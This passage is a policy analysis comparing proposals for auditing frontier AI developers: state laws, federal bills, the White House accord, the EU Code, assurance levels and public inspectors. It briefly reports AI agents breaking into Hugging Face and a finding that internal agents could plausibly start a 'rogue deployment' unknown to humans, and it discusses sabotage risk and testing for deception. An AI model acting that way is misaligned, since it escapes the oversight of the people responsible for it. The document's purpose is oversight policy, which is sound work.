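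The paper's remedies are common in other sensitive industries. The company can vet reviewers, log which files they open, give each reviewer only the access they need and keep the most secret documents in a supervised room. Illinois lets developers impose much the same measures. Banks and cloud providers already let private firms review their security, and these reviews often find weaknesses that the company can fix.

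Reviews also take up managers' and lawyers' time, and some of that work is the same however small the company is. The paper warns that reviews may be too expensive for small developers. This is less of a worry in Illinois, where the duty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The remaining problems bear more on whether the review reaches the right conclusion. Staff may censor themselves if they know an outsider will read what they write, which would make the review less likely to uncover problems. The plan may be too vague for a reviewer to judge whether the company followed it. And if the reviewer wrongly clears the company, the public and the board may worry less than before the review. Homewood and colleagues recommend choosing a competent reviewer, which is sound advice but assumes the company wants a competent review.

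### New York's proposal

New York State Senate bill S10373 (2026), which Senator Gounardes introduced on 15 May, would add a similar yearly check to the RAISE Act. The developer would have to hire a "third party verifier" to report whether it had followed its plan. The bill's fines match those in Illinois. If the bill passed before the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, the requirement would begin 30 days after the act does, about eleven months before Illinois's requirement.

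Unlike Illinois, the bill does not ask the verifier for a general assessment of internal controls. But it adds some questions that Illinois leaves out or only implies. For example, the verifier would have to point out where the plan needs more clarity or detail before anyone can properly assess compliance. A company that promised only to "sufficiently minimize the risk" could get a published comment that nobody can check the promise. This gives the company a reason to write a more precise plan without the state having to say what the plan should contain.

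The verifier would also check whether the company's redactions were lawful and whether its statements to the public or to officials conflicted with the findings. The verifier, not the company, would publish the summary, and officials could read the full report on request. The public would get only the summary, whereas Illinois publishes the report itself with redactions.

New York's bill would also deal with the shortage of auditors in stages. Until 2029, a developer could hire any verifier with no financial stake in it, and the bill sets no test of competence for those years. The state office in charge of the law would have until July 2028 to write rules for accrediting verifiers, covering their expertise and conflicts of interest. From 2029, developers could use only accredited verifiers. The office could revoke accreditation, bar a verifier's employees from taking jobs at developers for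 a time, and set how much access developers must give. It would review the rules every year in light of changes in the market and the science.

This is a fuller version of the argument that demand should come first. Companies would begin buying audits under loose rules, and the state would tighten the rules after seeing some results. The risk is that the early verifiers, whom the developers chose, would set expectations for later ones.

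### The White House accord

The federal version is looser still. It is a Joint Commitment that six companies signed with the White House on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised to adopt "robust internal controls" and to work with an "independent external auditor" to assess whether those controls worked. A committee of each company's board would evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports.

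An audit of whether controls work requires more than a compliance audit in one respect. A control can exist exactly as the company promised and still fail to stop a model from breaking into another organisation's systems, so the auditor may have to test it. How much more the audit requires depends on the standards for what counts as working, which the companies will write.

The September text gave no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the six companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each is to hire its external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

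Awkwardly, the companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the standards for the controls must be in place. An auditor could use the time to study the company, or could help to shape the standards and then have to judge the company against them. As Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The announced terms leave out much of what the two states spell out. They do not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what "independent" rules out, which records the auditor may see, whether any findings will be public, or what happens if the controls do not work. Duball found broad assessment requirements and no enforcement mechanism. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor calls for professional rules under the accord, partly to protect auditors "who do the work properly" from being undercut by those who do not. A careful audit takes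 longer and costs more, and under the accord a company could meet its deadline by hiring the cheapest auditor.

Supporters treat the accord as a beginning. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that "this is a start", and according to the text, the steps might later become law. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, objected to putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's hacking incidents.

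Under Illinois's SB 315, a developer may comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has approved, but only if the federal rules require independent audits and incident reports at least roughly equivalent to the state's own. A voluntary accord with no stated rules for auditors is unlikely to qualify. A company that hires an auditor by 31 December will probably still need an Illinois audit from 2028, and the same auditor could do both audits only if it met the state's requirements for competence and independence.

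## The case for audits against standards the company did not write

An auditor in Illinois could report that a company followed its safety plan exactly, even if the plan required very little. Supporters of a stricter approach would keep that compliance check, but would also have the auditor verify the company's safety claims about its models and judge its practices against laws, technical standards and industry best practice.

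Miles Brundage and colleagues give the fullest version of this view in their January 2026 paper. Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, a think tank that promotes audits of frontier AI. His 47 co-authors come from evaluation groups, universities and policy institutes, though not all of them endorse every claim in the paper.

Supporters of outside audits argue that a company deciding when its own model is safe enough loses money by waiting, and that its safety staff may face pressure to sign off in time for a launch. Brundage argues in *The Launch of AVERI* that companies should not be the only ones to certify that their guardrails are solid. The paper cites the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning against letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work.

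An auditor who works with several developers can also compare them. After seeing one company's filters withstand a month of attacks, the auditor can recognise that another's are weak. An auditor who only checks a company's records against its own plan would have no reason to notice this weakness.

But few of these outside standards exist yet. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI has no widely accepted audit criteria that are detailed enough, and that existing laws contain few substantive requirements. For now, an auditor would have to piece criteria together from the law, the company's promises, industry practice and expert advice on newer risks.

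### The eight principles

The paper sets out eight principles for these audits:

1. Auditors cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI.
2. They examine the whole company, including models that it uses only internally.
3. They state how much confidence their conclusion deserves, on a scale of four levels.
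4. They get deep access to non-public information, with security measures that protect the company's secrets.
5. They keep their findings current, and a finding lapses when the facts behind it change.
6. They are independent experts who have no direct financial stake in the company.
7. They follow a standard process but choose their own tests, and ideally write down what would count as a pass before they see any results.
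8. They report their scope, level of confidence, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The company's board gets the full report and the public gets a summary.

This list of risks is wider than those in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The authors judge that both laws cover misuse and unintended behaviour only in part and leave out social harms. They also compared their four categories with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of harms involving AI. The categories covered every incident that involved a frontier system and caused very significant harm.

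The paper's case for examining the whole company rests on what it calls "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the thing examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. In the earlier example, an invented company's filters blocked 96% of dangerous requests. But the auditor may have tested the public chatbot while a business customer was using a version with weaker filters. The company may loosen a filter or give the model a new tool a week after the audit. A model that refuses a dangerous request in a chat may still help with it when other software breaks the task into many small steps. And the public product may be secure while the servers that store the model's weights are not, in which case a thief could run the model without filters.

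To avoid these errors, the auditor examines the company's models and software, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. The auditor checks hardware because a company that cannot account for its computing power may be training or running models the auditor does not know about.

Governance and settings change at different speeds, so the proposal is for more than a single yearly visit. Auditors would review governance once or twice a year and return after a major release or a serious incident. Automated monitoring would track the settings that change from day to day.

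### The four AI Assurance Levels

At each higher AI Assurance Level (AAL), the auditor takes less on trust. A high AAL does not mean that a company is safe, because an auditor could in principle be very confident that the company's safeguards are poor.

| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
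| Access to models | Use several versions through a software interface, read their reasoning and switch some filters off | See part of the inner workings of key systems and samples of training logs, and remove all safeguards | See every model in full, with its training data and detailed computing records | Inspect weights, training data and settings, with logs that reveal tampering |
| Access to the company | Organisation chart, written statements and key staff | Safety documents, decision records, past incidents and staff from several departments | Any system, process or decision, and all relevant staff | Full access for several independently chosen teams |
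| Methods | Run private tests for dangerous abilities, attack the safeguards to a limited extent and review documents | Rerun some of the company's tests, attack the safeguards extensively and check that the audited model is the one in use | Monitor models and computing constantly, and review major decisions as they happen | Verify the hardware, inspect without warning and reward whistleblowers |
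| Can reveal | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps in safeguards or documents | Negligence, cherry-picked results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas sampled | Most concealment, and major training runs that the company did not disclose | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| Cannot rule out | Abilities that take skill to draw out, undisclosed systems and any intentional concealment | Problems in areas not sampled, long-running concealment and sophisticated fraud | Sabotaged monitoring, tampered hardware and collusion between several parties | Entirely new ways to cheat, and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
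| Estimated cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |

The invented company's promise that its filters would block 95% of dangerous requests shows how the levels differ. An AAL-1 auditor would attack the filters for a few weeks and read the safety officer's signed report. At AAL-2, the auditor would rerun some of the company's own filter tests, confirm that customers get the same filters, and ask staff why the signature was late. An AAL-3 auditor would have continuous monitoring and could see if someone loosened the filters in March. At AAL-4, auditors would allow for the possibility that the company had forged its logs.

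AAL-1 is a modest standard because its auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value. The paper concedes that such work would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. AAL-4 borrows from arms control. According to the paper, the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with an AI safety agreement.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be ready by mid-year if companies and auditors invested in it. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

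### What auditors have tried so far

When the paper came out, AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had reached. The authors count the evaluation group METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first examples. Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. It gave METR unredacted drafts of this argument to assess.

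METR (2026) later reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, again in unredacted form, and found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers the section on AI that automates research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. For this review, Anthropic shared a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR noted that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including Anthropic's internal research evaluations and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. Readers with only the published report could not have checked that evidence.

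The closest attempt at AAL-2 is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without humans knowing.

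This access went well beyond a test of one product. AAL-2 also requires auditors to base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves, by rerunning company tests, interviewing staff in several departments and confirming which model is in use. METR called the exercise a pilot and assessed only the risks from misaligned agents. The exercise is best described as a partial attempt at AAL-2.

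Two other exercises in the summer of 2026 fell further short. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the six days METR's investigators spent at OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on a scope that excluded how the agents' behaviour arose during training. An AAL-3 auditor would have had the authority to investigate that too.

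The other exercise was AVERI's test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. To hide AVERI's test questions from Google and the model's weights from AVERI, they ran the test in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even its operator cannot read. Both sides approved the code and put in their encrypted material, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. But AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services helped verify that the enclave was genuine. Google DeepMind (2026) expects the method to be most useful for sensitive evaluations, such as those of cyber abilities. The pilot could make higher-level audits easier, but it tested only one model and did not examine how Google makes safety decisions.

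### Licensed verifiers in American bills

The main legal version of this idea in the United States is the licensed independent verification organisation (IVO). Officials set the goal, and the IVO works out how to measure whether a company meets it. Virginia's SB 384 only orders a study of the idea, so it sets no audit criteria and requires no audits.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It would require large developers to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) certified by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to Cybersecurity Dive. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that the audits would take place twice a year. The draft would also restrict state laws on the subject for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

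Accounts of the draft differ on what the IVOs would judge. Cybersecurity Dive describes audits of whether companies met the law's transparency requirements. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes a broader review of whether companies followed their own plans and had adequate safeguards. The draft's definitions support the broader reading. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, they include "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", a term that would serve little purpose if IVOs checked only for transparency.

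ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reports that many observers thought the draft would not get out of committee. Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, presents the bill as part of the same framework. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the bill after its referral to two committees that day.

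#### Two checks in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) separates compliance from adequacy. A compliance audit would check whether a company had followed its own plan. Any frontier developer that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years would have to hire an auditor to do this every year.

This part closely follows the Illinois law but adds a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for the plans and review them at least once a year. Companies would still write their own plans, but the government could rule out the weakest ones.

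The adequacy check would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same three years. These companies would also have to hire a licensed IVO, which would judge whether their plan, governance, monitoring and safeguards were good enough. The IVO would report at least every six months and would have to consider models that the company used only internally. A smaller company with an equally dangerous model would face only the compliance audit.

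The company picks its IVO but does not write the criteria for the adequacy check. Congress sets the goal of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". An organisation that wants a licence proposes the tests, measures and methods it would use to judge whether a company meets that goal. The Under Secretary can grant the licence only after finding every part of the proposal adequate.

An IVO would also have a reason to be careful, because it would lose its licence if its methods became obsolete or if a model it had verified failed to meet the goal. In the second case, it could keep the licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company failed to make.

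The goal itself is hard to apply. Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. An IVO might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of a deadly pandemic, and two honest IVOs could reach opposite verdicts on the same model. Technical experts can estimate some of these benefits and risks, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk the public should bear for new medicines.

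CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including the proposal for outside assessments. It was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal requirement of this kind.

The bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit requirements for catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what this clause targets. If Congress passed the bill, the Illinois audit might never begin. Most of the companies covered by the Illinois audit would face a similar federal one, but the adequacy check could not begin until a year after the first IVO with room for a client got its licence.

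### Outside evaluators in the EU Code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is already in use. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk agree to run their own tests and also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the models. They must give these outsiders adequate access, information and time.

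The Code excuses a developer from outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a model that has already gone through the process. The second is when the developer started looking early and could not find a qualified evaluator. In that case, it must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception protects companies from a shortage of evaluators, but it also weakens the requirement most in areas with the fewest experts.

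The Code requires an evaluation rather than an audit. The developer decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it defined in its own safety plan, and the EU's AI Office supervises the result. An evaluator could report alarming test scores without having to say whether the company should release the model.

| Measure | Status | Who sets the criteria? | Does an outsider have to judge adequacy? |
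|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia SB 384 | Law that orders a study | Nobody yet | No |
| Great American AI Act | Draft, June 2026 | Congress, with IVOs that CAISI certifies | Probably, though accounts differ |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Bill in committee | The company, above a federal minimum | No |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Bill in committee | Congress sets the goal; IVOs propose the methods and the Under Secretary approves them | Yes |
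| EU Code of Practice | In use by its signatories | The company, within the Code's requirements | No, outsiders only evaluate models |

### Objections and replies

#### Cost

The fees for these audits are small for the companies in question, although the audits are expensive in absolute terms, especially at the higher levels. Brundage and colleagues describe their estimates of the fees as loose and very uncertain. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of the yearly revenue of a company that only just qualified as a large developer in Illinois. A company that spent $10 billion on AI over three years could pay for a $5 million audit every year with about 0.15% of that budget.

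Staff time and delay may matter more than fees. In AVERI's pilot, the enclave added less than 5% in computing overhead, according to the technical report. The greater burden was the staff work on legal agreements and code review. Some of that work should decrease as companies and auditors reuse contracts and tools. The paper also proposes matching the level of the audit to the risk, so that a developer a year behind the leaders would need only AAL-1.

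#### Standards that lag behind the technology

Official standards take years to change, while AI can change within months. Companies may also learn to meet whatever an auditor measures without becoming safer, a problem known as Goodhart's Law.

Brundage and colleagues would fix the goals of audits and let the methods change. Financial auditing in the United States already works somewhat like this. A public oversight board sets general principles and leaves much to the auditor's judgement. The FRONTIER Act similarly requires each IVO to explain how its tests will keep up with the technology. This flexibility makes audits less consistent, and Brundage and colleagues warn that if the rules become too flexible, companies can shop for a favourable opinion and auditors can cut corners.

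Flexible rules also do not improve the tests themselves. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and finds little agreement on which risks matter most. This is a bigger problem for adequacy audits than for compliance audits, because an adequacy auditor has to decide what a test result means. A compliance auditor can confirm that a company ran the test it promised even if the test is poor.

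#### Checks that come too late

Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of each decision. An auditor who arrives six months after a decision may find only the company's later explanation of it. The bill requires developers and IVOs to keep assessment reports and supporting materials for five years, but that clause does not cover what developers must record while training a model. The Under Secretary could add a rule on training records to the minimum requirements for safety plans. AAL-3 would address the problem more directly, since its auditors review major decisions as the company makes them.

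#### Liability shields

Some proposals would protect developers from lawsuits if they submit to an audit or gain certification. Supporters think this would encourage companies to take part and make the law more predictable. But a company could pay for an easy audit and get legal protection in return. Brundage and colleagues say that broad protection in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off. They think the case for protection is strongest when a user deliberately misuses a model in a way that even the best safeguards could not plausibly have prevented.

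The FRONTIER Act limits lawsuits against the IVO but leaves the developer open to them. If a model that a licensed IVO had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury that resulted from its wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. Because they could not sue it for careless work, the IVO's incentive to assess models properly would have to come from the threat of losing its licence.

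Auditors need some legal protection. They have far less money than the companies they examine, and one large claim could ruin them, so without protection they might turn down the riskiest models. The paper also describes the threat of a company suing its auditor because a critical report hurt its sales or share price. The bill's immunity covers losses from a catastrophe, so it does not appear to prevent such a lawsuit. An IVO could therefore have more legal protection after wrongly approving a dangerous model than after publishing an honest report that cost its client money.

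## The case for public inspectors or publicly appointed auditors

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company would still choose and pay the licensed organisation that examined it. People who hold the fourth position think this undermines the audits. An auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient, and a company that can choose among several auditors has a reason to pick the most lenient one. They want a public body to inspect AI developers, or at least to decide who does.

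The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) compares AI with cars, aircraft and medicines. Drug companies cannot certify their own products as safe, and drivers do not rely on a carmaker's own crash tests. The memo argues that AI safety claims still come entirely from the company or a vendor it selected. This claim overlooks the government institutes that already test some models, though they see only what companies agree to show them.

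Supporters have three main designs. Governments can test models themselves, as the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, do. An industry-funded body can set and run the tests under public supervision, as Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposes. The Federation proposes a clearinghouse, a federal office that would accredit auditors, help fund them and assign them to companies.

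| | Government testing | Hassabis's standards body | Clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the examiner? | The government, which uses its own staff | The body itself | The clearinghouse, from a list of accredited auditors |
| Who pays? | Taxpayers | Mostly the AI industry | Developers that opt in to a fee |
| What powers does it have? | To test models and advise | To set the tests and run them with federal agencies | To accredit auditors and assign them |
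| What can it make a developer do? | Nothing | Nothing at first; later, pass its tests before selling a model in the US | Nothing, unless the developer opts in or a law requires it |

### Governments that test models themselves

The US centre, housed in NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, began in 2024 with two agreements. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced that Anthropic and OpenAI would give the centre, then called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements, and Anthropic and OpenAI renegotiated theirs, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

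The centre has since changed its name again. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing. An inspector, unlike a point of contact, can also visit companies that do not want to come forward.

Government testers do find problems. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list multiple vulnerabilities found by the UK institute but none found by the US centre. But these tests are evaluations, not audits, so they would not reveal that the invented company's safety officer signed the report a day late.

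Neither institute can force a company to act on its findings. The UK institute has more influence because it works with agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister. Transformer found that nobody in the federal government or at the leading companies has a legal duty to listen to the US centre.

The US government as a whole has shown that it can stop a model. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, and the administration delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it. The centre seems to have tested one of the Anthropic models only days before it went offline. But Transformer reports that the outcome depended mostly on a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. They did not have to consult the people who understood the model, who had no power over it themselves.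 A proper inspectorate would have both the expertise and the authority.

### An industry-funded body under public supervision

Hassabis's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that polices US brokerages. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA writes and enforces rules, licenses professionals and charges its members fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it.

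Hassabis proposes in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the AI version would first choose a set of benchmarks. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", regardless of its country of origin or whether its developer released the weights. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt.

Developers would share each frontier model with the body up to 30 days before release. Testers would measure the model's abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and look for signs of deception or attempts to get around guardrails. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories would help with tests related to national security. At first the body would consult developers on the tests. Later it would write its own and keep them secret, so that companies could not train their models to pass them.

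Sharing would be voluntary at first. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US market. Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

Paying collectively removes one conflict of interest, because no single company could dismiss an examiner who failed its model. But the companies could still share an interest in easy tests. Much would depend on the board, which Hassabis wants to include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The essay does not specify who would appoint them, and if the companies did, they would still collectively choose who judges them.

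The timetable is also tight. Thirty days is at the short end of what Brundage and colleagues allow for their lowest level of assurance, and the UK institute ran out of time for some of its tests on Astra. The body would mainly examine models. Its listed tasks do not include checking whether a company had followed its safety plan, so a developer in Illinois would still need its yearly audit.

### How far the talks have gone

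Hassabis published the essay on 14 July 2026 and wanted the body running "before year-end". He claimed in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that the heads of the other major labs agreed at a high level. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal. According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been involved in developing it.

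The federal part then stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, writes that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body. 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, also names Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, as an opponent, and adds that the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

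OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned a body without government oversight, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

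SAFA's planned work is closer to auditing than what Hassabis's essay proposed. According to 李, SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, specify how companies should fulfil their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA would run tests itself, how it would divide the work with the US centre, or who could join. The group did not expect Meta and many open-source developers to be in the first round of assessments. Stan adds that nobody had set out what enforcement powers SAFA would have.

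The people under discussion for SAFA's leadership included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, a former White House science adviser. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who works on AI safety at the US centre, were possible scientific advisers. The working group had not yet approached everyone on the list. Hiring Christiano would give SAFA credibility, but the government would lose one of its best-known experts.

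Without a federal supervisor, SAFA would lack the public oversight in FINRA's design. Its standards could still be more consistent than those each company would write for itself, but three companies would found the body that judges them. Federal policy then moved further from public appointment. Under the White House accord, companies are due to hire their own auditors by 31 December, so SAFA may arrive too late to accredit the first auditors.

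According to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Elon Musk has suggested another arrangement, in which leading American and Chinese developers would test each other's models before release. Rivals have the skills to do this and no wish to go easy on each other, but they also have reason to exaggerate each other's faults and to learn each other's secrets.

### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

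Under the Federation's clearinghouse proposal, private firms would conduct the audits, but companies would not choose their own auditors. The clearinghouse would accredit firms that met minimum standards and, as a neutral intermediary, assign one to each audit. The government would oversee the accredited firms directly. Developers that joined would pay fees to finance the system, partly so that new auditing firms could afford to enter the market.

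Suppose the invented company's auditor reported both the late signature and the weak filters. Under the Illinois law, the company could hire someone else the following year. With a clearinghouse, the auditor's next assignment would not depend on whether the company was pleased. A clearinghouse goes further than American financial auditing, in which a public board, the PCAOB, oversees auditors but companies still pick their own. It resembles a trial in Gujarat, India, that assigned auditors to factories at random.

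In its memo, the Federation argues that Congress should have agencies supervise private auditors instead of setting up a government inspectorate, partly because of two recent Supreme Court decisions. *Loper Bright* reduced the weight that courts give to agencies' reading of the law, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. The Federation expects such decisions to erode neutral technical oversight by agencies.

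The opt-in fee is a weakness because a developer with something to hide could decline to join and lose only any reputational benefit of membership. A legislature could fix this by requiring an audit every year, as Illinois does, and accepting only auditors the clearinghouse assigned.

### Pay and expertise

Some doubt that a government can hire people good enough to inspect these companies. According to FedScoop, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee that skilled testers could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted an organisation that could attract talented people for "tours of duty", and acknowledged that this would take resources.

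The US centre has few staff. Transformer puts its 2026 budget at about $15 million, a third of it from a loan. The UK institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* puts the US budget at roughly a tenth of the British one, which is about the ratio without the loan.

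These figures suggest that the shortage is largely one of money. The UK has built a larger institute, and the Federation credits even the underfunded US centre with consistently rigorous evaluations. The draft Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million for the centre, about 3% of the yearly AI spending of a company that only just qualified for the FRONTIER Act's adequacy check. A narrower bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would provide $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed. Hassabis wants industry to pay because a standards body would need top researchers and a great deal of computing power.

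### Political pressure

A public inspector does not depend on the company for income, but it does answer to politicians. The best evidence for this objection comes from the US centre, where the White House removed the new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in April 2026. Transformer notes that accounts of the removal attributed it partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

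In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Reports of that order prompted Ted Budd, a Republican senator, to send the *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) to Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. By October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the same two men, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

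In November PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre still had no permanent leader and was still not publishing its research. If the centre found something alarming in a model, the public would have no regular way to hear about it. None of this shows that anyone altered a test result.

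Supporters reply that Congress should write the centre into law, as the AI Security and Innovation Act would do. This would make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish the centre, but would not necessarily stop a president from replacing the director. A legal duty to publish results would address the more immediate problem of suppressed findings, because officials would have to break the law to withhold them.

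A clearinghouse would spread the risk across several auditing firms, so that no single appointee decided every finding. But an administration could still pressure whoever accredited and assigned the firms.

### Capture by industry

The companies can also gain influence over their inspectors. Hassabis's body would depend on the companies' funding and consult them about its first tests, and SAFA would not even have a federal supervisor. According to 李, some people in the industry told The Information that SAFA could become a barrier to entry because open-source developers and other competitors might have little say in standards that later applied to them. Bill Gates and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, have also criticised the idea of AI companies policing themselves.

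The usual reply is to have a government regulator oversee the industry body, as the SEC oversees FINRA, and develop its own secret tests. Direct government testing avoids the funding problem but has its own conflict of interest. The Commerce Department, which houses the US centre, exists to promote economic growth, and Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving the centre to the Department of Energy, State or War for this reason.

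### Access that companies can withdraw

Both government institutes depend on companies' cooperation. A developer that dislikes a report could offer less access next time, or offer it too late for testers to finish. Defenders of the voluntary system can point out that five leading American developers have signed agreements with the US centre. But the developers' cooperation may not be wholly voluntary, because companies that have seen the government block a model have a strong reason to stay on good terms with it.

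The rules they are cooperating under are not public. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had finalised a voluntary testing framework in August without releasing it. A month later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it barred companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the UK institute could lose access to American models even if it has good relations with their developers.

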